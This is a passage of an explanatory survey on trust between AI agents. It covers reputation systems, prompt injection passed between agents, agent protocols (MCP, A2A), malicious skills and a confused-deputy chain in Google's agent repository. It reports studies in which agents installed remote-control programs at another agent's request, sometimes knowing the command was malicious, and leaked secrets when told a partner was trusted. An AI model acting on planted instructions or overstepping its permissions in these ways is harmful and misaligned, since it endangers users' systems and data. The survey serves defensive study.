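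The method was tested in a simulation of one agent, with results averaged over 400 runs. The simulation used random numbers in place of real check results, so it involved no language model. For the first 80 steps, each kind of check succeeded about 90% of the time. The success rate for accuracy checks then dropped to 30%, while the rate for behaviour checks stayed at 93%. The system withdrew a high-risk permission, which had a threshold of 0.55, an average of 3.1 steps after the drop.

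The paper doesn't report how often honest agents wrongly lose permissions, but its settings suggest that this could happen often. Each failure counts three times as much as a success, so a check that succeeds 90% of the time gives a score of 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1), or 0.75. Old evidence loses only 1.5% of its weight per step, so three steps after the change the accuracy score would still average about 0.7. That drop could have lowered the overall score by a tenth at most. For the overall score to fall below 0.55 so quickly, it must typically have been about 0.6 or less while the agent was still honest, so a few unlucky checks could also have pushed an honest agent below 0.55.

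### False ratings and new names

A mobile operator can take its own measurements, while programs that deal with strangers often depend on ratings from others, which can be false. ERC-8004, a standard introduced in January 2026, lets anyone register an AI agent on a public blockchain and rate other people's agents. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the records, including more than 150,000 ratings, from three blockchains up to 13 May.

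The registry accepts almost any number as a rating and summarizes ratings with a plain average. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this attack but not the inflation of scores. Among agents with ratings on a 100-point scale, the median agent needed one more top rating to reach 90, which would have cost between $0.0027 and $0.055.

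The numbers often measured different things, too. Some people used a scale of 0 to 5 for entries labeled "review", and others used 0 to 100. Elsewhere in the registry, the "rating" was an agent's revenue in dollars.

Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probably coordinated because the first money in their accounts could be traced to a common source. Shared funding does not prove coordination, but the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels. Removing the flagged ratings would leave 87% of the rated agents on one blockchain with none.

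They recommend a median or trimmed average, a fixed range for each type of rating, a limit on each reviewer's influence, and more weight for reviewers with evidence of a real transaction. An attacker has to supply about half of the ratings to control a median. That is hard when identities are expensive, but easy for someone who can create accounts for a few cents each.

*Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) compared several ways of handling unfair ratings and found that no single method withstood all six attacks it tested. The beta reputation system failed when attackers used many identities and discarded each after one rating. Another method, which discounted dishonest raters, also failed because raters who appeared only once left too little evidence to judge them by.

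A party that can easily create new identities can also escape its record. In the beta system, one good outcome and seven bad ones give a score of 0.2, so returning under a new name raises the score to 0.5. Jøsang and Ismail left this problem unsolved and assumed that nobody could change identity.

A system can remove the incentive by treating newcomers as badly as known cheats, but then honest newcomers suffer. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modeled this mathematically with players who meet at random, can change their names for free and occasionally make mistakes. They proved that no stable arrangement could achieve much more cooperation than one in which newcomers accept poor treatment until they build a good record. An entry fee lets established players trust newcomers from the start, but it shuts out people for whom joining isn't worth the fee.

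Another remedy is to tie each identity to something hard to copy. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) recommends a unique real-world identifier. For robots, Gil and colleagues cite work that uses the direction from which radio signals arrive. If messages from ten supposed robots all come from the same direction, they may come from one transmitter.

A system can also limit losses without deciding who is honest. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a payment system in which each agent limits how much it will risk on each agent it trusts, and payments to strangers must pass through a chain of these links. In the paper's example, only two links lead from honest agents to dishonest ones, and each has a limit of 10. The honest agents can therefore have at most 20 at risk at any time, even if the attacker invents thousands of identities behind those links. In tests with up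 to 10,000 false identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit. New providers, including honest ones, pay a fee for their first link.

New components are less of a problem in the mobile framework, because measurements such as missing patches are available as soon as a component starts. A software update makes a component's history harder to interpret, because the component may keep its name and stored scores even though those scores describe the old version. If the operator deletes the old scores, the outlier check has nothing to compare the new ones with.

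### Where to keep the scores

A central system can score the components, or the components can score one another. Cho and colleagues prefer a central system because a compromised component could mislead the programs that control the network with false scores. Jøsang and Ismail reduce this danger by giving less weight to raters with poor reputations, but a component with an excellent record of carrying traffic can still lie about its neighbours.

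A central system also has more data, and the operator has only one evaluator to protect. But an error in that evaluator can affect every component at once, much as a registry's error can affect many networks in internet routing. Cho and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which programs close to the components collect measurements and calculate scores, while a central system sets the thresholds for the whole network.

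In networks that follow the open O-RAN specifications, these scoring programs could run as add-on applications called rApps and xApps. An attacker who altered one could change every decision that depends on it. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026) proposes checking the integrity of these applications while they run, which requires a secure verifier and a reliable definition of a known good state. Attestation could reveal tampering with a scoring program, but it would not flag an intact program whose threshold had fallen from 0.80 to 0.60, because the program would be working as designed.

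## Language-model agents that act on requests from other agents

AI agents built on language models mostly send each other ordinary text, whereas the parts of a mobile network exchange measurements and commands in fixed formats. A single message between agents can both report a fact and ask the recipient to delete a file. If the recipient has the tools to do so, it can act on the request before any person has read it.

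### How a request passes between agents

Suppose an employee asks a research agent to summarise a supplier's manual and put its tables into a spreadsheet. The research agent can search documents but can't run programs, so it messages an operations agent that can. Dividing the work also helps because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

The operations agent's model receives the message as part of one long text, which also contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), earlier messages, and the results of any tools the agent has used. The model continues the text, and if the continuation contains a command for a tool, the surrounding software runs it.

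Markers separate the parts of the text a model reads, and developers train models to treat those parts differently. But a marker shows where the software put a passage, not who wrote it. If somebody plants an instruction in a supplier's manual and a research agent repeats it in a message to another agent, the instruction appears in the same part of the text as a genuine request from an employee would. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for placing text in material a model reads so that the model treats the text as an instruction.

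An agent can receive another agent's messages labelled as if they came from a person. In the conversations between language models in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025), the software delivered each model's messages to the other as "user" messages, the label normally given to a person's messages.

A digital signature could prove that the research agent sent the message, but not whether the words came from the employee, the agent itself or the manual. The operations agent is safe only if every request that reaches it reflects what the employee wants, and it cannot confirm this from the text alone.

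### The same request by three routes

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) suggest that safety training mostly covers conversations with people. If so, the refusals models learn from it may carry over poorly to requests from other agents. They based this hypothesis on an experiment at the University of Calabria.

They gave agents access to a computer's terminal, through which the agents could run commands, and tried to make them install a program that would let an outsider control the machine. The tests took place in isolated virtual machines, and every agent's system prompt asked it to work securely. The request arrived in one of three ways:

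- **Direct:** the request was in the user's message.
- **Document:** the user asked an ordinary question, and the agent found the request in a document it looked up.
- **Peer:** a second agent passed the request to the agent with the terminal.

The results differ greatly between versions of the paper. The last column of the table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded, calculated from the detailed results in the latest version.

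| Route | Models that complied, earlier version (17 models) | Models that complied, latest version (18 models) | Successful attempts, latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 41.2% | 94.4% | 74% |
| Document | 52.9% | 83.3% | 58% |
| Peer | 82.4% | 100% | 81% |

The difference comes mainly from the number of attempts. The earlier version used a single malicious command. The latest version combines two messages with three commands, so each model faced six attempts on each route, and a model counts as compliant if any of the six succeeded. If a model had an independent 30% chance of complying with each attempt, it would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶) of counting as compliant.

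This way of counting is appropriate when an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. The share of successful attempts is a better guide to how a model responds to a single request. By that measure, requests from a peer agent were only slightly more effective than direct requests.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model to resist all three routes in the earlier version. In the latest version, it complied with one of six direct attempts, one of six document attempts and four of six attempts from a peer. Overall, the peer route was the most effective in both versions, while documents went from being more effective than direct requests to less effective.

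The averages also combine models that behaved differently. Four of the 18 models (Llama 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) refused at least half of the attempts that came directly from a user. Together, these four complied with 6 of 24 attempts from a user but 18 of 24 from a peer. The other 14 models complied slightly less often with a peer (70 of 84 attempts) than with a user (74 of 84).

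This pattern fits the hypothesis, because only a model that refuses people can start refusing less. Some of the rise among the four may be chance, since a group selected for low scores on one test tends to refuse less often on the next, but chance is unlikely to explain a threefold increase.

In 11 of the 80 successful direct attempts, the model identified the command as malicious and ran it anyway. A user would have had little warning, because in about nine out of ten peer attempts the system still produced the output that its legitimate task required.

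### Other explanations for the peer result

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply different security rules depending on who sends an instruction, but the routes they compared also differed in other ways.

The system prompt also changed on the peer route, where it included an instruction that other agents would call on the receiving agent to complete specific operations. This gives the agent a reason to carry out requests from any sender, so it might have complied just as often if the prompt had named a human administrator as the caller.

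The text of the request also differed between the two routes. On the direct route, the model received the whole malicious message, including the wording meant to persuade it. In the paper's printed peer example, the second agent received only the command. A model may refuse the longer message because it looks suspicious but run the bare command because it contains fewer warning signs.

Sending the command through a peer also split the decision between two agents. The first could see the surrounding material but did not have to run the command, while the second had to run it knowing much less about where it came from. Similarly, an accountant who pays every invoice a colleague forwards may be relying on a check the colleague never made.

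The agents also had very broad access. When the researchers replaced the terminal with a narrowly limited tool, none of the three models they tested complied with a peer's request. The direct and document routes still worked, so the restriction did not make the agents safe in general. The result therefore depends on the receiving agent's authority as well as on how its model responds.

All 18 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and developers have released several generations since then. The percentages therefore don't describe the agents in use at the end of 2026.

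A cleaner test would give a model the same text twice, with the same tools and standing instructions, and change only whether the sender is a person or an agent. Buyl and colleagues came closer to this. In some conversations, the model learned from the system prompt only that it was talking to another AI. In others, the prompt described a relationship, such as a long collaboration. Models trusted their partner clearly less with the first kind of prompt than with the others, and the researchers concluded that models do not place more trust in a partner just because it is an AI.

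This is evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which an AI sender is enough to make a model less cautious. However, the study measured trust through questionnaires, investments and changes of opinion, and did not test harmful requests. Its conclusion is also compatible with the Calabria result, because the system prompt on the peer route described a working relationship.

### Trust and confidential information

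An agent can also do harm by answering a reasonable request too fully. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a project manager's agent that needs staff costs for a budget. A payroll total, such as $50,000 a month, would be enough, but the agent that holds the records may add names, individual salaries and home addresses.

The researchers wrote 19 scenarios in which one agent keeps confidential information and another wants help. Six are set in a company, seven on a deep-sea expedition and six in a colony on Mars. They recorded 1,488 conversations, using four language models and three frameworks (software that passes messages between agents). Each scenario had three trust levels, labelled 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

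These numbers are labels for instructions, not measurements. The agents played human characters, such as a warehouse manager and an employee. The manager's prompt said either that the manager did not trust the employee at all or that the manager trusted him very much. The experiment therefore tested how a model responds when its instructions describe somebody as trustworthy.

The study uses two measures. The over-exposure rate is the share of conversations in which the final output contains more than the task needs. Authorisation drift is the variance of that rate across the trust levels. If the three rates are *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃, and their average is *r̄*, then with equal weights

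drift = ((*r*₁ − *r̄*)² + (*r*₂ − *r̄*)² + (*r*₃ − *r̄*)²) / 3.

For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 0.05, 0.22 and 0.71. Their average is about 0.33, which gives a drift of 0.078. The table compares the four models in the same framework, AgentScope.

| Model | Over-exposure, low trust | Middle | High | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.027 |
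| Qwen | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.031 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.078 |

Every model revealed more as the stated trust rose. DeepSeek's rate of revealing too much also rose from 0.38 to 0.56 in AutoGen and from 0.26 to 0.47 in LangGraph. At the low trust level, it was about three times as likely to reveal too much in AutoGen as in AgentScope, so an engineer who tested a model in one framework could not assume the same rate in another.

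A system can have low drift and still be unsafe. AutoGen had the lowest drift of the three frameworks, 0.007, partly because it already revealed too much at low trust. Drift is also measured as variance, which doesn't show whether over-exposure rose or fell. In one company scenario in AutoGen, over-exposure fell from 0.8 at low trust to 0.4 at the other two levels, but drift was still positive. The published drift for LangGraph, 0.0296, does not match its three average rates, which give about 0.009. The over-exposure rates are easier to interpret than drift.

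Xu and colleagues call their finding the trust-vulnerability paradox: trust helps agents work together but also leads them to reveal more. Their experiment gives better evidence that trust increases disclosure than that it improves cooperation. For Llama-3-8B, the paper reports task success of 0.71 at high trust and 0.05 and 0.22 at the other two levels, the same numbers as the model's over-exposure rates. In many of the scenarios, the second agent's task is to obtain the secret, so success and exposure are almost the same event. Measuring the benefit of trust would require tasks that an agent can complete without learning anything confidential.

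Some of the exposure may also have been sensible. In one scenario, the warehouse is on fire and an employee asks for the door code to help carry the gold out. Many human managers would give a trusted employee the code. The researchers could count any sensitive detail as exposure, and they describe the result as an upper bound.

The rate was higher in emergencies and other unexpected situations (0.41) than when the second agent impersonated someone with authority (0.20). The researchers explain that an obvious deception is easier to detect than a request that looks like normal cooperation.

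The main comparison covers 19 scenarios, three trust levels and six pairings of model and framework, which makes 342 combinations. Even if all 1,488 conversations belonged to it, each combination would have an average of just over four, so the overall rise with trust is much more reliable than the result for any one scenario. The agents also had no tools, network access or memory of earlier conversations, so the study doesn't show how often agents in ordinary use would leak information.

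### Splitting secrets and adding a guardian

Xu and colleagues tested two defences separately, on DeepSeek and Llama-3-8B. The first divides a secret among several agents so that reconstructing it requires a minimum number of pieces. The second adds a guardian agent that checks a reply before it goes out and can allow it, shorten it, block it or ask for verification.

| Model and defence | Over-exposure, low trust | Middle | High |
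|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, none | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek, split secret | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek, guardian | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B, split secret | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3-8B, guardian | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Both defences helped most at high trust, where they roughly halved the rate at which Llama-3-8B revealed too much. At low trust, splitting the secret raised the rate for both models. The researchers attribute this to the extra messages that the agents exchange, which count as slight exposure under the strict measure. With either defence, more than a third of high-trust conversations still revealed too much.

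How well splitting a secret among agents protects it depends on how often each agent gives away its piece. Suppose a secret is split among five agents, and any three pieces are enough to reconstruct it. If each agent reveals its piece 20% of the time, independently of the others, a requester who asks all five obtains the secret about 6% of the time. If each reveals its piece 70% of the time, the requester succeeds about 84% of the time, more often than if a single agent held the whole secret. Requiring all five pieces would lower this to 17%, but then losing one piece would make the secret unrecoverable.

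The five agents are also unlikely to be independent if they use the same model and have the same description of the requester. A message that persuades one will probably persuade the others, just as the same overflow stopped both of Ariane 5's navigation units.

A guardian based on a language model has a similar weakness, because it also has to judge text. Lupinacci and colleagues warn that attackers can deceive models that check other models. They propose using conventional software to check an agent's tool commands against fixed rules before they run, with stricter checks for commands that need special privileges. This software would not have to decide whether the agent that sent the request deserved trust. But it could block only what its rules covered, and a harmful action can consist entirely of permitted commands.

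### Asking a model whether it trusts another

An operator might want to know in advance how readily an agent will rely on its partners, and the simplest method is to ask the agent. Buyl and colleagues compared asking with two less direct measures, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each conversation was between two copies of the same model.

The researchers first tried to build trust between the two copies. In some conversations the copies exchanged a few friendly messages, and in others the researchers inserted a friendly exchange they had written themselves. They also used system prompts that described the partner as trustworthy, with or without a friendly exchange. They then measured the effect in three ways.

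The first was a psychological questionnaire designed for people in close relationships, with 18 questions about whether the partner is dependable, predictable and worthy of faith. The second was a set of investment games. The model received an imaginary budget of up to $100,000 and decided how much to give a partner, who would receive a multiple of that amount and decide how much to return. The third was a persuasion test, in which the partner argued against the model's usual answer to a question and the researchers recorded whether the answer changed. They used 434 disputed yes-or-no questions and 1,225 comparisons between pairs of politicians.

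For each question and model, the partner made the same argument whatever had come before it. With no attempt to build trust, the argument changed 36% to 78% of answers to the disputed questions, depending on the model. Every way of building trust raised the persuasion rate significantly, although the friendly messages had nothing to do with the question.

The other measures gave different results. After friendly conversation, GPT-4o's and Gemini's questionnaire answers showed much more trust in their partners, while DeepSeek's barely changed. But DeepSeek was especially easy to persuade after such conversations. When the stakes were high in the investment games, it gave its partner less after attempts to build trust.

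Measures of the same type rose and fell together across the different ways of building trust, but the correlations between types ranged from low to strongly negative. For example, combining friendly conversation with a trusting system prompt had the greatest effect on persuasion and the worst effect on investment.

These correlations compare methods of building trust, averaged over three models, so they don't show how well one model's stated trust predicts its behaviour in a particular conversation. The scoring may also have weakened them, because the researchers measured each change from the model's answer without any trust-building, and a model that already gave the most trusting answer couldn't show an increase. Even so, an operator who wants to know whether an agent will obey a bad request should test it with similar requests, because neither a questionnaire nor an investment game is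 a reliable substitute.

### Learning whom to rely on

Models can also learn from a partner's past performance, which is a better reason to rely on that partner than a friendly conversation. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question, several other agents' answers, and a record of how those agents had answered earlier questions. The record, as the paper defines it, doesn't include which answers were correct. The model has to work that out from the earlier questions, some of which may be easier for it than the new one.

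The first series of tests used two other agents, one always right and one always wrong. The researchers trained small models with rewards for correct final answers, then swapped the two agents' behaviour, so that the one with the good record gave the wrong answer. When the agents also explained their reasoning, the swap changed accuracy by about five percentage points at most. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, so the models were mostly judging the current answers and ignoring the record.

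They also depended heavily on getting at least one good answer. After training, one small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, solved 64.9% of a set of mathematics problems by itself. When it was trained to use other agents' final answers, and both agents then gave wrong ones, it solved only 5.4%.

Zhou and colleagues therefore split the task in two. In the first stage, the model sees only the record and writes a description of how reliable each agent is. In the second, it sees this description, the new question and the current answers. This prevents a persuasive new answer from influencing the description. When the researchers also rewarded Qwen 2.5-3B for naming the reliable agent in the first stage, it solved all the mathematics problems on which the agents explained their reasoning. One agent was always right, so the model could do this by copying that agent.

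The same reward backfired when the model received all the information at once. The model learned to identify the reliable agent from clues in the current answers instead of from the record, so its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 73.0% to 62.2% when the agents gave only their final answers.

The researchers then tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, without further training. Each model had four partners and a record of five earlier questions. In the hardest version, one partner was always right and three deliberately gave wrong answers. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, when the partners gave only their final answers.

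| Model | Alone | With partners' answers but no record | With the two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.0% | 90.0% | 100% |

The strongest models picked the reliable partner more than 85% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice among four. The gains in accuracy are less certain, because the test had only 40 questions, so each is worth 2.5 percentage points. When the partners were ordinary models of varying ability that tried to answer correctly, the method sometimes lowered accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 90% to 85%, perhaps because the best partner was a closely related model that added little.

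Using the record also creates a risk. When Zhou and colleagues made the reliable partner give a wrong answer and an unreliable one give the right answer, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. The same swap had hardly affected the small models in the first tests because they had not learned to use the record. The researchers acknowledge that a partner with a good history may later fail or come under an attacker's control.

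These tests measure the accuracy of answers, so they can't show whether GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro would refuse a harmful request from another agent. A good record is also weaker evidence about requests than about answers. The research agent in the earlier example could summarise a hundred manuals correctly and then pass on an instruction that somebody had planted in the next one, even though its model and record hadn't changed. Trust-gated capability control, which withdraws an agent's permissions when its scores fall, would respond only after a check detected the problem, and by then the operations agent might already have run the command.

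## AI agents that install skills and connect to outside tools

When an operations agent runs a command that somebody planted in a supplier's manual, it uses permissions that an employee gave it for other work. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, a term decades older than language-model agents.

### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident that gave rise to the term "confused deputy", which happened in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on how people used the programming language. To let it write the statistics file, the staff gave it permission to write any file in its home directory, which also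 contained the company's billing file.

One customer told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, and the company lost its billing data.

Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and "became wrong" when the staff added the new permission. Checking file names inside the compiler would have been a poor fix, because some customers might have good reason to write to that directory, and somebody would have had to update the check whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The underlying problem was that the compiler acted with two authorities, its own and the customer's, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file.

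The general fault is that a program receives authority for one purpose and uses it for another. Tymshare first fixed this by letting the compiler state which authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would supply one for the output file. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not send output there.

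AI agents are especially prone to this fault because they accept requests as free text, often from several sources, while a single set of permissions covers everything they do. The fault can also occur without text. Researchers at Manifold Security found that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, did not check whether the click that starts one of its built-in tasks came from the user (Constantin, *AI agent security*, 2026). Another browser extension could imitate the click and make the assistant read the user's email.

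### What the Model Context Protocol checks

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. When the project released a new version of the specification on 28 July 2026, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Suppose an agent that manages a building's heating uses a client in its software to connect to a weather service's server. The server lists its tools, with a name, a description in ordinary language and the input format for each. It can also specify the format of a tool's results and add notes about the tool's behaviour, such as that it only reads data. The language model uses these descriptions to choose a tool, and the server may change the list later.

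Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat notes about a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each client decides how much weight to give them. Model Context Protocol (2026) explained this compromise in a March blog post. Every request to a server includes the client's name, version and capabilities, as reported by the client itself.

Authentication is optional in the Model Context Protocol. Where developers use it over the web, the protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies OAuth, the system behind "log in with" buttons. After the user approves a request, an authorization server issues an access token, a credential that permits certain kinds of action on one server. Each server must reject tokens issued for any other.

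Some MCP servers pass requests on to another company's service and identify themselves to it in the same way whichever client is asking. A stranger's client might then use consent the user gave to a different client, which is known as a confused deputy problem. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires these servers to ask for the user's consent for each newly registered client. It also forbids a server to forward the token it received, so the server needs a separate token for the other company's service.

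None of these checks shows that a tool works as described. In one of the specification's examples, a weather tool must return the temperature as a number, but the unit, Celsius, appears only in the description. If the service switched to Fahrenheit, a reading of 72 would still pass the format check. A tool that returned correct forecasts but also sent a copy of every request to a third party would pass too.

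The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but the protocol cannot enforce its principles on consent and safety, according to its overview page. *MCP's Auth Hardening*, a review of the July version by the security company Tigera, written before that version's final release, says the protocol also leaves agent identity, authorization of individual requests, delegation and audit to its users.

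### Agent cards

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Official Specification* describes a protocol for communication between independent agents that may be opaque, meaning that neither can see how the other works.

Each agent publishes an agent card at a standard web address. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must give the agent's name, description, version, connection addresses, and accepted kinds of input and output. It must also list the agent's "skills", which in this protocol are advertised abilities such as translating a document. The card can also state how callers must log in. Callers send their credentials separately from the message, through ordinary web security.

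A caller's only information about an unfamiliar agent comes from the agent's card, so somebody who substituted a false card could redirect the caller's requests or remove the login requirement. A digital signature on the card prevents this, but AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation for a software framework for agents, explains that signing and checking are both optional. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* adds that a valid signature shows who issued the card and that nobody has altered it, but not that the agent is safe or reliable.

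The card also contains less information than a farm machine's conditional certificate, because it must list what the agent can do but need not state the conditions under which the agent does it well. If a developer replaced a translation agent's language model with one that was poor at legal documents, the card could still list translation, and its signature would still be valid.

### Skills in eleven agents

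A skill, in the more common sense, is a package of instructions, code and other files that an agent uses for a particular kind of task, such as preparing a tax form. A user installs the skill once, often from a public marketplace, and the agent loads it whenever the skill seems relevant. The user has given the agent access to files, commands and the network, and the skill's author influences how the agent uses that access.

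In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open-source agents to see what safeguards, if any, separate a skill's text from the agent's most sensitive operations. They built a program, TrustProbe, to search for weaknesses.

TrustProbe first traced the agents' source code and found 1,566 paths leading to operations such as running a command or opening a file. For each path, a language model wrote a plausible skill containing a unique marker. TrustProbe then installed the skill, ran the agent in a fresh session and recorded every sensitive operation. If a skill failed to reach its target, the language model could revise it and try again.

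A failure counted only if the agent carried out the operation, the marker appeared in the data the operation received, and the program had followed the expected path. Because the marker existed only in the skill, its presence in that data showed that the skill's author could control the operation. The researchers also required separate evidence of harm, such as a test file the agent had altered or a made-up secret it had disclosed.

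They verified 104 vulnerabilities, on 6.6% of the paths. Every agent had at least one, and the most vulnerable had 24.

| Type | Verified vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Running an attacker's command | 49 |
| Disclosing files | 27 |
| Modifying files | 22 |
| Sending network requests to an attacker's address | 5 |
| Running an attacker's code inside the program | 1 |
| **Total** | **104** |

Approval controls gave limited protection. About a third of the vulnerabilities they could have stopped could still be exploited under the strictest settings that could run unattended.

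A skill is supposed to direct the agent, so its text can legitimately reach a command. A backup skill, for example, has to copy files. Wang and colleagues therefore allow text from a skill to reach a sensitive operation, but only if something has validated it for that operation, the user has agreed to that kind of use, or the program that enforces the limits can still see where the text came from. They found no adequate validation in any of the agents, and no way to tell a skill's instructions from the user's. The count therefore measures missing checks, each of which a malicious skill author could exploit.

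The number of vulnerabilities found depends on the test conditions. All 11 agents ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with permissive settings and almost always without a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits the damage a program can do). None of the agents uses a sandbox by default. Testing the same software with a model that refused more requests might have produced a lower count.

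The researchers then removed the skills and sent the same instructions as ordinary user messages. Only 33 of the 104 vulnerabilities could be exploited this way. The researchers attribute the difference to the agents' software, which often instructs the model to find a matching skill and follow it. This is plausible, but the comparison favours skills because all 104 vulnerabilities had already been exploited once through a skill, some after several revisions. An agent may also behave differently each time, so repeating the skill runs would have shown how many of the 71 failures were due to chance.

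Published skills use the same paths. Wang and colleagues installed 633 of them on compatible agents, and 743 of the 2,963 runs (25.1%) went through a path the team had found vulnerable. These skills were not necessarily malicious, but small edits turned 15 of them into complete attacks. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found 157 malicious skills in circulation.

### A triage agent in Google's code repository

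In June 2026, researchers at Pillar Security told Google about a confused deputy in the public repository of its Agent Development Kit, software for building agents. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how it arose. A triage agent read each pull request, a proposed change that anyone can submit, and could comment on it and add labels. More powerful agents reviewed code and followed other instructions, but only when a trusted contributor called them in a comment.

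The triage agent posted its comments through an account called adk-bot, which had collaborator status on the project, so they passed the check meant to keep outsiders from calling the more powerful agents. An outsider could plant an instruction in a pull request that led the triage agent to post a comment calling one of those agents. The check correctly identified adk-bot as the comment's author, but the request came from the outsider.

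Lisichkin tested this on a replica of Google's setup. The agent that answered the call had a credential that let it edit other people's comments and submit reviews, but not change the project's code. An attacker could have used that credential to make it look as though a maintainer had asked for a review of a malicious change and an agent had approved it. A maintainer would still have had to accept the change. Google declined to pay a reward because the attack depended on deceiving a person, but made the repository more secure.

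Around the same time, Google added two more agents to the repository with the same weakness. One analysed problems reported by the public, and the other wrote code to fix them when a trusted contributor asked. The analysing agent also commented as adk-bot, which let it start the fixing agent. The credentials within reach included a long-lived access token for adk-bot and a key to a Google Cloud project.

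Lisichkin recorded the whole chain on video, ending with the theft of the token. He could not tell from public information whether the token allowed changes to the main code. Google replied that any code would have gone through an internal review before reaching its codebase. It had removed the affected workflows by 2 July.

Lisichkin notes that each part of the arrangement was reasonable by itself. A public triage agent is useful, and so is a review agent that only maintainers can start. But the rule for starting the powerful agents was safe only if a comment from a collaborator expressed a collaborator's wishes. That was no longer guaranteed once an agent that read strangers' text could post as a collaborator.

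The same fault can cross from one protocol to another. *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from October, describes attack chains that the security specialist Anas Mohiuddin demonstrated. In these attacks, a planted instruction passes from one agent to the next and reaches an MCP server that may hold passwords for internal services. Antipov advises treating messages from other agents as untrusted and authorising sensitive actions separately.

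### Permissions that fit the task

The most direct defence is to give an agent only the permissions its present task needs. An agent that summarises manuals can read documents but cannot run programs or send email. However persuasive a request is, the agent cannot take on a new purpose that needs a permission it lacks. In the peer-request experiment at the University of Calabria, for example, replacing the terminal with a narrow tool blocked every request from a peer.

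MCP supports this by letting a client start with a few permissions and ask for more when a server refuses an action. But the client is supposed to combine the new permissions with those it requested before, so that it does not lose access it may need again. Suppose one server handles both a company's documents and its email:

| Task | Permission needed | Permissions the agent then holds |
|---|---|---|
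| 1. Summarise a manual | read | read |
| 2. Save a spreadsheet | write | read, write |
| 3. Email a supplier | send | read, write, send |
| 4. Summarise another manual | read | read, write, send |

The agent needs no more authority for the fourth task than for the first, but an instruction planted in the second manual could now make it email confidential files to a stranger. To prevent this, the operator would have to issue a new, narrow token for each task. Short-lived tokens help only if renewing them does not restore the full set of permissions.

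Narrow permissions also don't stop an agent from misusing the access it still has. An agent allowed to email suppliers can send a confidential price list to the wrong one. And a permission can be broader than its name suggests. In Google's repository, permission to manage problem reports included permission to change what other people had written in them. The skills study does not measure how much limiting permissions to the task would help, because its main test gave the agents broad access.

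### Signatures on skills and cards

A signature on a skill or an agent card reveals when a different party has supplied it, such as a stranger who replaces a skill on a download site with their own version.

A skill's signature remains valid if the author turns malicious or sells the skill together with the signing key. It also remains valid when the skill is used for a different purpose. A signed skill that deletes temporary files may be harmless on a test machine but destructive on a server where another program keeps its only records in the temporary folder. Signing and checking are both optional, and each is of little use until the other is common. The repair of internet routing has been slow for the same reason.

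A signature on the package is not enough if the agent doesn't track where the text came from after loading it. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a record of origin until a tool runs, so that a check could apply stricter rules to a command that came from a skill, but they did not build or test this. Where the agents they examined took a skill's involvement into account, the result was that more actions were approved automatically, so a better record would improve safety only if developers also reversed that policy.

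### Keeping data apart from instructions

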